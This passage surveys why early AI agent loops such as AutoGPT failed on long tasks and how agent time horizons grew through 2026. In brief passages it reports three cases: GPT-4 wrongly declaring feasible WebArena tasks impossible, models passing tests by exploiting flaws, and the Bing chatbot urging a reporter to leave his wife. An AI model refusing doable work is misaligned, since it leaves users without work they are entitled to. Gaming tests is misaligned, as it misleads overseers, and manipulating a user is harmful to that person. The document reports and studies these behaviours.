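The most favourable results come from Yang, Yue and He's *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (June 2023). They adapted AutoGPT to two simulated environments and compared it with agents that other researchers had trained specifically for each one by imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy demonstrations of the task.

WebShop is a simulated online shop with more than a million real products from Amazon. The agent receives a request for a product, such as a folding faux-leather storage box of a certain size and below a certain price. It succeeds only if it buys the right product with the right options. ALFWorld is the text game about household chores that Yao and colleagues had used to test ReAct. A typical chore is to heat a mug and put it on the countertop.

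| Agent | WebShop (50 requests) | ALFWorld (134 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | 22.7% | 30.6% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24.0% | 48.5% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14.0% | 8.2% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12.0% | 7.5% |

In ALFWorld, AutoGPT with GPT-4 completed 65 of the 134 games and the trained agent completed 41, even though AutoGPT had only 35 steps per game and the trained agent had 50. GPT-4 had not been trained for these chores and worked from a description of the goal and the available actions, plus a few examples of how to use the actions.

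The WebShop result is closer to a draw, because a gap of 1.3 percentage points on 50 requests is less than one purchase. The trained agent averaged higher (57.7 against 46.1) on WebShop's other measure, which gives partial credit for near matches. It always bought something, whereas AutoGPT bought something in 68% of cases, partly because AutoGPT had 20 steps instead of 100. Yang and colleagues reasonably reply that a real shopper might prefer no purchase to a wrong one, but AutoGPT's purchases were wrong about two times out of three.

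The researchers conclude that AutoGPT has shown its potential for practical use. The ALFWorld score shows that a general model in a simple loop could beat a specialised one, which was surprising in 2023. The evidence for practical use is weaker, because the agent failed three out of four shopping tasks. The researchers also acknowledge that two simulated environments can't represent the full range of real tasks.

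Several features made these tasks easier than the ones AutoGPT's users had in mind. The agent had only a few possible actions. In WebShop it could search, click, go back or buy, so it had little opportunity to start a different project. The episodes were short, and each action immediately produced a new page or a line of text describing the result. The goal was precise, and the environment supplied everything the agent needed to reach it.

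Yang and colleagues also gave the model more help than the original AutoGPT did. Tool instructions alone worked poorly, so they added one to three examples, and performance improved significantly. Even with this help, the score of 48.5% on ALFWorld was well below the 71% that ReAct reached in 2022 with its best set of worked examples. The longer list of thoughts, plans and criticisms in AutoGPT's format did not obviously help.

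The choice of model mattered more than anything else in the study. On ALFWorld, the same loop did about six times as well with GPT-4 as with GPT-3.5 or Claude. Vicuna, a small open model, scored zero on both ALFWorld and WebShop. On WebShop, at least, it failed because it could not produce replies in the required format.

The researchers then tried giving each model suggestions from the trained agent. On WebShop, five suggestions at each step raised GPT-4's success rate from 24% to 32%, higher than either system achieved alone. On ALFWorld, the trained agent often repeated suggestions, such as going to the same cabinet. GPT-4 rejected about 85% of its suggestions there and improved slightly, to 51.5%. GPT-3.5 was more easily misled, and its score fell from 7.5% to 3%.

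Other agents also repeated themselves on the same 134 games. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) presents a toolkit for building systems from several cooperating agents, whereas it classes AutoGPT as a single agent with many tools. In its tests, both ReAct and a two-agent version of it sometimes got stuck repeating a mistake because the model had missed an obvious fact about the physical world. Adding a third agent, which stepped in at the first signs of repetition with reminders such as that you have to pick an object up before examining it, improved performance by 15% on average. Language models already contain such facts in some sense, so the gain came from putting the right one in the prompt at the right time.

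### Working websites

ALFWorld and WebShop are simplified worlds. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) was meant to be closer to ordinary office work. It uses working copies of four kinds of website: a shop, a discussion forum, a site for managing code, and the administration pages of an online store. Its 812 tasks include finding out when the user last bought shampoo and posting a question in the right part of the forum. When a task requires changing something on a site, a program then checks the site to see whether the agent made the change.

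The researchers tested agents with a much simpler loop than AutoGPT's, in which the model received only the goal, the current page and its previous action. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample, taking an average of 110 seconds per task, so the tasks were not long by human standards.

Some WebArena tasks are deliberately impossible, and the first version of the prompt included an instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible. GPT-4 then labelled 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. When the researchers removed the instruction, GPT-4's success rate on feasible tasks rose from 8.6% to 13.0%, but it also identified far fewer of the impossible ones. GPT-3.5 had different problems, such as making up answers or repeating an invalid action until it ran out of steps.

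GPT-4 was also inconsistent. The researchers wrote many tasks as variations on a template, and GPT-4 completed every variation for only four of the 61 templates they analyzed. Copying one named code project is simple, for example, but copying all of Facebook's projects means repeating the operation without losing track. An agent's success at one task was therefore poor evidence that it could do a similar one, which may help explain why AutoGPT's early demonstrations looked so much better than users' own attempts.

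*WebATLAS* (2025) treats the human score on WebArena as evidence that many of the tasks cannot be done, and uses a cleaned-up set of 165 instead. The original data don't fully support that conclusion, since Zhou and colleagues attribute half of the students' failures to misreading the task or leaving it incomplete. Scores have risen a great deal in any case. *WebOperator* (2025) lists an agent built on GPT-4o, now an old model, at 53.0%.

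### Open-ended computer tasks

The tests closest to what AutoGPT's users wanted came from ARC Evals (now METR), which studies whether AI systems could become dangerous. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes four agents the group built, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. The group aimed to make them about as capable as agents the public could already use. The agents ran in a loop much like AutoGPT's, and three of them could delegate parts of a task to fresh copies of themselves.

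The 12 tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to setting up a language model on a rented server. The agents completed only the easiest ones. They often wrote plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they consistently failed to overcome difficulties that came up in complex tasks. In one run of more than a hundred actions, the agent first had to research a particular person. It left an identifying detail out of the instructions it delegated, researched someone else with the same name, and based its later work on that person.

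The study's 48 runs were too few to give precise success rates, and its purpose was to look for dangerous abilities rather than to measure usefulness. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that their results don't establish an upper limit on what the models could do. They expected that further training could turn the existing models into much more competent agents, even without targeting these tasks.

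### Length and feedback

No single experiment varied task length and feedback separately, but the scores fit a fairly clear pattern. The table covers GPT-4 agents only.

| Task | Length | Feedback during the task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld chores | Up to 35 steps | The game responds to each action | 48.5% |
| WebShop purchases | Up to 20 steps | New pages, but no warning about a wrong product | 24.0% |
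| WebArena tasks | About 2 minutes for a person | New pages, but no check on the overall goal | 14.4% |
| GAIA Level 1 | About 7 minutes for a person | Search results, but no check on the answer | 14.4% |
| GAIA Level 2 | About 10 minutes for a person | Search results, but no check on the answer | 0.4% |
| Iron tools in Minecraft | 135 rounds on average | The game reports missing materials and errors | 3 runs of 3 |

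GAIA gives the clearest evidence that length matters, because the same version of AutoGPT answered 21 questions correctly at Level 1 and only one at Level 2. However, the longer questions also need more kinds of tools, so length is not the only difference. *AgentBench* (2023), which tested 27 models in eight environments, also lists poor long-term reasoning, poor decision-making and trouble following instructions among the main obstacles to usable agents.

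In Minecraft, by contrast, AutoGPT made its iron tools every time, even though it took far more rounds than any GAIA question should need. The game's feedback could show exactly what was wrong, for instance that the agent needed seven more iron ingots, so a mistake delayed the run but did not ruin it. In GAIA, a search that finds the wrong study looks much like one that finds the right study, and nothing corrects the agent before it answers.

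The ranking in the table is only approximate because the agents differed in their prompts, tools and step limits. But the goals that made AutoGPT famous, such as increasing the user's net worth, were at the difficult end on both counts. An agent with that goal may have to wait weeks to find out whether any of its steps made money.

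## Why did they fail on long tasks?

They failed mainly because GPT-4 made small mistakes fairly often and seldom noticed them. Over fifty steps, even a small chance of error at each step makes failure likely. AutoGPT and BabyAGI added other problems, such as memories that lost results. But GPT-4 also failed at short planning puzzles that needed no memory or tools, so better programming around it could have solved only part of the problem.

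### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps that must all go right, and each step goes right with probability p regardless of what happened before. The probability of finishing the task is then pⁿ.

| Per-step reliability (p) | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Length at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 7.7% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 steps |
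| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 steps |

A model that gets 95% of its steps right will seem dependable to someone who checks a few of them, but it finishes a 50-step task only about one time in 13. Raising its reliability to 99% makes it about eight times as likely to finish. The last column's formula, ln(0.5)/ln(p), comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues' *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which argues that small gains on short tests can hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish. This may be why a loop that was nearly useless with one model became useful with a somewhat better one.

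In March 2023, the month AutoGPT appeared, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used similar reasoning in a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one word at a time, basing each on the words before it. The argument assumes that reliability stays the same throughout a task and that the model never corrects a mistake.

AutoGPT's Minecraft runs contradict the assumption that mistakes are never repaired. It took an average of 135 rounds to make iron tools and succeeded in all three attempts. If a single mistake had ended a run, an agent that was right in 99% of rounds would have completed only 26% of runs that long, and its chance of completing three in a row would have been less than 2%. AutoGPT almost certainly made mistakes and recovered from them, because it kept getting feedback from the game about what was wrong.

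### Adding a critic

Most of the tasks people gave AutoGPT had no such reports, so its prompt asked GPT-4 to criticise its own work in every reply. Self-criticism can repair errors, but it can also replace something correct with something wrong. Let e be the chance that a step goes wrong, r the share of wrong steps that the critic repairs, and c the share of correct steps that it spoils. The chance that a step is wrong after the criticism is then:

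e(1 − r) + (1 − e)c

The first part covers the errors that remain, and the second covers the new ones. The table shows the formula's results for a 50-step task with an initial error rate of 5%.

| Errors repaired (r) | Correct steps spoiled (c) | Error rate after criticism | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | No critic | 5% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 0% | 0.5% | 78% |
| 90% | 5% | 5.25% | 6.7% |
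| 50% | 5% | 7.25% | 2.3% |

These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of AutoGPT. Real steps differ in difficulty, and some mistakes don't matter. But the numbers show why a critic can easily do harm. At this error rate there are 19 correct steps for every wrong one, so a critic that catches nine errors out of ten still makes things worse if it changes one correct step in twenty to a wrong one.

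A critic helps only if c, the share of correct steps it makes wrong, is below er/(1 − e), where e is the model's error rate per step and r is the share of errors the critic repairs. This limit is lower for more accurate models. If the critic repairs 90% of errors, the limit is 4.7% for a model that errs on 5% of steps and 0.9% for one that errs on 1%.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 answer a question, review its answer for problems and answer again, with up to two rounds of review. They used school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions whose answers depend on combining several facts (HotpotQA).

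| Test | First answer | After two reviews | With reviews that stop once the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

For the last column, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as GPT-4 was right, so a review could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. Accuracy rose on all three tests with the answer key and fell on all three without it. GPT-4 could evidently correct some of its mistakes, but it could not tell which answers needed correcting.

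On the maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 6.5 percentage points after it reviewed its answers. The reviews must have spoiled at least 6.8% of its correct answers, and more if they fixed any wrong ones. That is worse than the 5% in the table above. The exact figure is uncertain because the sample was only 200 questions. But the three other models in the study also lost accuracy, and none of the three review prompts the researchers tried on GPT-4 Turbo improved on its first answers.

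GPT-3.5 did far worse, with its accuracy on CommonSenseQA falling from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of reviewing its answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test often look relevant, so asking the model to look for problems can push it to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one.

Earlier studies had reported that self-correction worked well. Huang and colleagues found that some of these studies, including the one that introduced Reflexion, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop correcting. Another had left useful instructions out of the first prompt and included them in the review prompt. When they put those instructions in the first prompt, the model's first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

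In these tests, the model received no new information between attempts, whereas AutoGPT received search results and error messages. The findings therefore apply best to mistakes that such feedback doesn't reveal, such as reading about the wrong clinical trial in GAIA.

Later models may be better at correcting their own mistakes. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a range of openly available models, including some with no special training in long reasoning, often corrected errors planted in their written reasoning. Correcting a planted error within a single answer is probably easier than finding one's own mistake thirty steps later, but the result suggests that models already had some of this ability, which later training could strengthen.

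### Planning with blocks

AutoGPT and BabyAGI also relied on GPT-4 to decide which steps to take. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues at Arizona State University, 2023) tested that ability separately, using Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which a planner rearranges coloured blocks into given stacks. The planner can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The puzzles had three to five blocks, and the prompt contained all the rules. A program called VAL then checked whether each plan obeyed the rules and reached the goal.

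GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld puzzles, or 34%, when the prompt included one worked example. It solved 14% of a set of delivery problems. The researchers then renamed the objects and actions in Blocksworld, which makes no difference to an ordinary planning program. GPT-4's score fell to 4% with misleading names and 2% with random ones. It averaged about 12% across the different kinds of problem.

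Valmeekam and colleagues distinguish between knowing what actions are available and putting them in an order that works. Language models are good at the first because they were trained on so much text about how people do things. Someone reading a plan for a wedding or a marketing campaign may check only that the actions make sense. The order matters more in Blocksworld, where a plan fails if it picks up the blue block before removing the red one on top of it. This helps explain why AutoGPT's plans impressed readers but often failed when the program tried to carry them out.

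A follow-up, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), added a critic. One copy of GPT-4 wrote plans and another checked them, until the critic approved one or they reached 15 attempts. GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 puzzles with a single attempt and 55 with the critic. Some of that gain may have come from the extra attempts. When VAL replaced GPT-4 as the critic, the total rose to 88, an early example of the external checks that a later section covers.

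The GPT-4 critic approved 92 of the final plans, including 38 of the 45 that were invalid. These figures overstate how often it approved invalid plans, because the process stopped at the first approval and the count leaves out most of the invalid plans it rejected along the way. The count also leaves out valid plans that it wrongly rejected.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on arithmetic puzzles, colouring problems and planning. In almost every case, self-criticism made the results worse than a single attempt, and more rounds made them worse still. In the formula above, c was too high, and GPT-4 rejected so many of its own correct solutions that it lost more than it gained.

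Many researchers had expected self-criticism to work because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Stechly and colleagues doubt that this applies to a language model, which may be recalling something similar from its training whether it is finding an answer or checking one. Kambhampati and other colleagues argued more broadly in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that what the models do is "approximate retrieval of plans". The low scores on disguised puzzles fit this view well.

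But the claim that language models can't plan was too general. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 solved none of 360 difficult new planning tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program in the comparison solved 234. Gemini did worse when the names in the tasks were disguised, but it still matched the strongest conventional programs, so it was not just recalling familiar plans.

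Self-criticism has worked less well with the models in between. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested GPT-4o and three other models, and found that a method called Self-Refine never beat a single attempt by more than five percentage points. With every prompting method, 46% to 64% of plans for solvable tasks included a step that was impossible at that point, and these plans made up 89% of the failures.

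### Does the failure rate stay the same?

The pⁿ calculation also assumes that an agent is as reliable at step 40 as at step 4. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) found that agents' scores in METR's data roughly fitted a constant chance of failing for each minute a skilled person would take to do the task.

On this model, an agent has a half-life. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed half of the tasks that took people 59 minutes, so it should complete 80% of 19-minute tasks. METR estimated that it completed 80% of 15-minute tasks, which is reasonably close.

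Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of smaller ones, and that agents were not very good at recovering after failing one of them. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, whereas a constant failure rate would have left them at about 0.4% on the longer ones. People may be better at repairing mistakes, although Ord points out that the human figures combine people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

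AutoGPT's GAIA scores fell faster with task length than a constant failure rate per minute of human working time would predict. It answered 14.4% of the Level 1 questions, which took people about seven minutes each. At a constant failure rate, it would have answered about 6% of the Level 2 questions, which took about ten minutes each, or about 15 questions instead of the one it did answer. This calculation is rough, and human working time probably understates how much harder the Level 2 questions were for AutoGPT, because they also needed more kinds of tools.

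Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had allowed the failure rate to vary during a task, and the rate appeared to fall for every model. That would be surprising if agents' mistakes accumulate, because the failure rate should then be highest late in a task.

But the decline in the failure rate may only reflect the mix of tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with 99% reliability per step, and half are hard, with 90%. The agent then completes 63% of 10-step tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, that result would imply that it completes about 10% of 50-step tasks. With the mix, it completes 31%, because nearly all the long tasks it finishes are easy ones. The average failure rate per step therefore seems to fall with length, although it is constant within each task.

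Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curve of success against task length can't rule it out, because the same curve could come from failure rates that fall, stay constant or even rise within each task.

Zhao's solution is to compare repeated runs of a short task with a single run of a longer one. Two runs of a 30-minute task take a human as long as one run of a 60-minute task, but only the longer task has a second half hour. If late steps are riskier than early ones, an agent should succeed at both short runs more often than at the single long one.

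This test pointed to a rising failure rate for the five strongest models in an older set of METR data, and for three of the five models that Zhao could test the same way in a newer set. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the test pointed to a rising rate for none of the ten models. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues, which can't be confirmed from the data. Zhao recommends testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

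### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues ran a more controlled test of this kind. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and then showed them one word at a time. For each word, the model had to look up the number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and making it longer did not make any step harder.

Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. But even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes by the 15th step. That means its average reliability was at most about 95% per step, so it got worse as it went along.

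One possible reason is that models struggle with longer prompts. Another is that a model continues the pattern in front of it, so a record full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely. To separate these explanations, the researchers edited the record of earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at step 100 than at the start, so length itself did some harm. When they added more errors, accuracy dropped further.

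The largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at step 100 when the record of earlier steps contained no errors, but they got worse when it did. Increasing model size therefore mostly solved the problem of task length, but not the problem of earlier mistakes. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not get worse when the record contained errors.

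Telling models to recheck their earlier answers gave mixed results. Some Gemma models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy collapsed. Qwen3 models that could reason before answering sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing a model only its most recent steps worked better because it left fewer of the model's own errors in the context.

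Adding up numbers is much simpler than what AutoGPT did, and the study did not include GPT-4. But AutoGPT was vulnerable to the same problem because each prompt contained GPT-4's recent replies, including the bad ones. Its database search may have made this worse. The search favoured passages resembling the recent conversation, so a stuck agent would tend to retrieve records of the last time it was stuck.

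### Going off the track

Robotics researchers had described a similar problem more than a decade earlier. Around 2009, Stéphane Ross, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network to play the racing game SuperTuxKart by copying his own driving. It drove well for a few seconds, then drifted to the side and fell off the track. Ross was a good driver and had stayed near the middle, so the network had few examples of what to do near the edge. A small mistake put it in an unfamiliar position, where it was more likely to make another.

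Ross and his adviser, Drew Bagnell, worked out how bad this could get. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) states their result for a learner that makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations its teacher encounters. Over T steps on its own, the learner can make as many as εT² mistakes. If it could return to familiar situations immediately, it would make only about εT mistakes on average.

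*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal explanation. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t − 1). If the learner is completely lost from then on, it gets that step and all the remaining ones wrong, which is T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities for an error rate of 1% gives:

| Task length | Expected wrong steps if the learner recovers at once | Expected wrong steps if it never recovers | Upper limit (εT²) |
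|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 steps | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

Doubling the task's length more than triples the damage when the learner can't recover. The learners in both columns have the same error rate in familiar situations, so a test of single steps would not tell them apart.

Ross's remedy, DAgger, was to let the network drive while he supplied the steering he would have used, then retrain it on those corrections. After a few laps it stayed on the track. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) explains that when mistakes are recoverable, this replaces T² in the limit with μT, where μ is the maximum number of wrong steps a single mistake can add. If that maximum is five, the limit for the 50-step task falls from 25 wrong steps to 2.5.

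The journalist Timothy B. Lee applied this idea to AutoGPT and BabyAGI in Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025). Language models first learn by imitating human writing, and he argues that early models drifted much as Ross's car did. GPT-4 would make a small mistake, fail to correct it and become more and more confused.

His best example was a chatbot conversation. In February 2023, a New York Times reporter talked for more than two hours to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, and it eventually declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five rounds. This is only one conversation, but it suggests that GPT-4 could drift even without AutoGPT's loop.

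Lee's comparison, which he presents as his own opinion, is plausible but inexact. Ross's network was trained on many examples of good driving, whereas GPT-4's training data probably included very few records of a language model choosing commands from a list, so AutoGPT faced unfamiliar situations from the first step. The εT² figure is a worst-case limit and doesn't predict how often a particular agent will fail.

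Lee's article also quotes an early reviewer who complained that BabyAGI "kept changing task number one instead of moving on to task number two". Drift could explain that, but so could the program's code, which gave GPT-4 no list of finished tasks. The model could easily put a reworded version of the first task back at the top, even without an earlier mistake.

### Memory, goals and tools

BabyAGI's memory passed on the names of earlier tasks but not their results, which would have caused trouble for any model. A better model might have worked around this by copying important results into the names of new tasks, but changing the program was simpler.

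AutoGPT's memory was better, but its small context window still forced it to drop earlier steps. The running-total experiment suggests that a larger window would not have solved the problem, at least for smaller models, which got worse with a longer record even when it contained no mistakes. That task needed only the latest total, so forgetting the rest did no harm. But a research report needs facts from much earlier, and AutoGPT had no reliable way to keep those facts while discarding its failed attempts.

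Memory loss can't fully explain why agents repeated themselves. ReAct kept its full history in the prompt, including evidence of its failures, but still got stuck repeating failed actions in the ALFWorld household chores.

Vague goals, such as increasing a person's net worth, made the programs look worse than they were, but AutoGPT was unreliable even when the goal was clear. It failed nearly all of the GAIA benchmark's Level 2 questions, each of which had a single correct answer.

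Poorly chosen tools and prompts did more measurable damage. When people picked GPT-4's plugins, it scored about twice as high as AutoGPT on GAIA's Level 1 questions. Removing one instruction from the WebArena prompt raised GPT-4's success rate on feasible tasks by about half. But with hand-picked plugins, GPT-4 still correctly answered fewer than 10% of GAIA's Level 2 questions and none at Level 3.

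The Blocksworld results separate these causes most clearly. The goal was precise, the rules and starting position were in the prompt, and the model had no tools to misuse and nothing to remember from earlier steps. GPT-4 still failed about two-thirds of the time. Poor memory, vague goals and bad tools can't explain those failures, although they could add to them when GPT-4 ran inside AutoGPT.

There is no large collection of AutoGPT and BabyAGI runs with the first serious mistake marked in each, so the closest evidence comes from other agents. Sinha and colleagues searched another team's annotated records of failed runs for cases in which an agent repeated its earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimate that this describes about 48% of the failures on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA. They classified the runs by judgement, so these figures are approximate. If they are roughly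 right, most failures on GAIA, where AutoGPT did especially badly, began with something other than an agent repeating its own mistakes.

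## When did simple agent loops begin to work, and what had changed?

Simple agent loops began to do useful work between mid-2024 and early 2025, mostly in programming. The basic cycle had hardly changed since AutoGPT. The most visible change was that AI companies had started to train models by having them attempt tasks that a computer could mark.

The programming company StackBlitz makes Bolt.new, which builds a working app from a single written request. Its chief executive, Eric Simons, said on a podcast in December 2024 that the company had tried to build something similar early that year, but the models "just weren't good enough" to write accurate code. Around the middle of the year, his developers tested a new generation of models and decided they could now build the product. Understanding AI quotes Simons and notes that many other agents for programming, research and operating a computer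 appeared from the second half of 2024.

This is useful evidence because the company and the idea stayed the same while the models changed. But Simons was looking back on a success he was also promoting, and his developers had presumably learned something from the first attempt. A measurement that covers many models gives a better date for when simple agent loops began to work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

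METR, which tested GPT-4 agents in 2023 under the name ARC Evals, measures a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would take to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models, describes the method.

For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model makes six attempts at each task, inside a scaffold that gives it tools and limits its time and tokens. A program scores the results, and METR's staff look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the test.

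METR then fits a curve to the results. One way of writing it is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success.

GPT-5 shows what this means in practice. On METR's original set of tasks, it had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, copied to the forum LessWrong. Those two points put b at about 0.8, and the rest of the curve follows:

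| Time a person needs | Predicted success for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 90% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The same formula predicts 99% success only for tasks of about half a minute. That figure is an extrapolation, as METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

The 50% is also an average over tasks with very different success rates. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

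### From three minutes to five hours

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives new estimates for 14 models, using an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The table shows five of these models and GPT-4o, which METR tested on the new tasks in a separate comparison.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 |
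| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes is consistent with AutoGPT's results on GAIA, where even the easiest questions took people about seven minutes and AutoGPT answered one in seven of them. GPT-4o came out more than a year after GPT-4, and its horizon was hardly longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months after GPT-4o, had a horizon of an hour, so the largest increase came in the same period as StackBlitz's second attempt.

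METR estimates that the horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The values depend on which tasks METR includes. Its newer task set lowered GPT-4's horizon by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake, reducing recent models' values by up to 20%, so the later rows of the table are probably somewhat too high.

The early jump may look more dramatic than it was. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time a task takes people. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for the models, but that difficulty rises steeply beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both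 are tenfold increases.

On this reading, a modest improvement in the models could have taken them from GPT-4o's 5 minutes most of the way to half an hour. That may be one reason agents seemed to start working suddenly. It also means the later rise from one hour to five, which looks smaller on METR's chart, may have needed a larger improvement.

### Off the end of the scale

METR's tasks can no longer measure the newest models precisely. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 12 hours shouldn't be taken literally, because few of the tasks are very long, and for many of the long ones METR has only a guess at how long a person would take. People had completed just five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.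 METR's David Rein also called the measurement "extremely noisy" in a post quoted by Understanding AI.

But even the bottom of that interval is about 90 times GPT-4's horizon, so the improvement is real, though its size is uncertain. It also surprised people who follow these measurements professionally. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in mid-January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by early March she thought this was much too low.

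METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of them. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement than on code, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

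### Learning from tasks with answers

Until 2024, AI companies spent most of their training budgets on pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate human writing. During 2024 they moved a growing share to post-training, particularly reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely.

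Suppose a model is being trained to repair a faulty program. It makes several attempts, and a computer runs a set of tests on each. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in the attempts that passed, and less likely to repeat those it made in the ones that failed. No person has to grade the attempts, so a company can repeat this millions of times. In some of the successful attempts, the model makes a mistake and then fixes it, which gives it practice it can't get simply by reading good code.

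Part of the reason companies didn't train GPT-4 this way as soon as AutoGPT failed is that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model only if it already succeeds at the task sometimes, since otherwise there is no success to strengthen. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 50-step task about once in 13 attempts. At 80%, it finishes about once in 70,000, and would learn almost nothing from any practical number of attempts.

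The other requirement is a reliable score. A computer can check whether code passes its tests or a sum has the right answer, but it can't easily tell a good legal brief from a bad one. Companies had earlier used reinforcement learning with scores from a second model that predicted which replies people would like. This mostly affected how a chatbot behaved in conversation, and gave the model much less practice at finishing a long job.

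### Reasoning before acting

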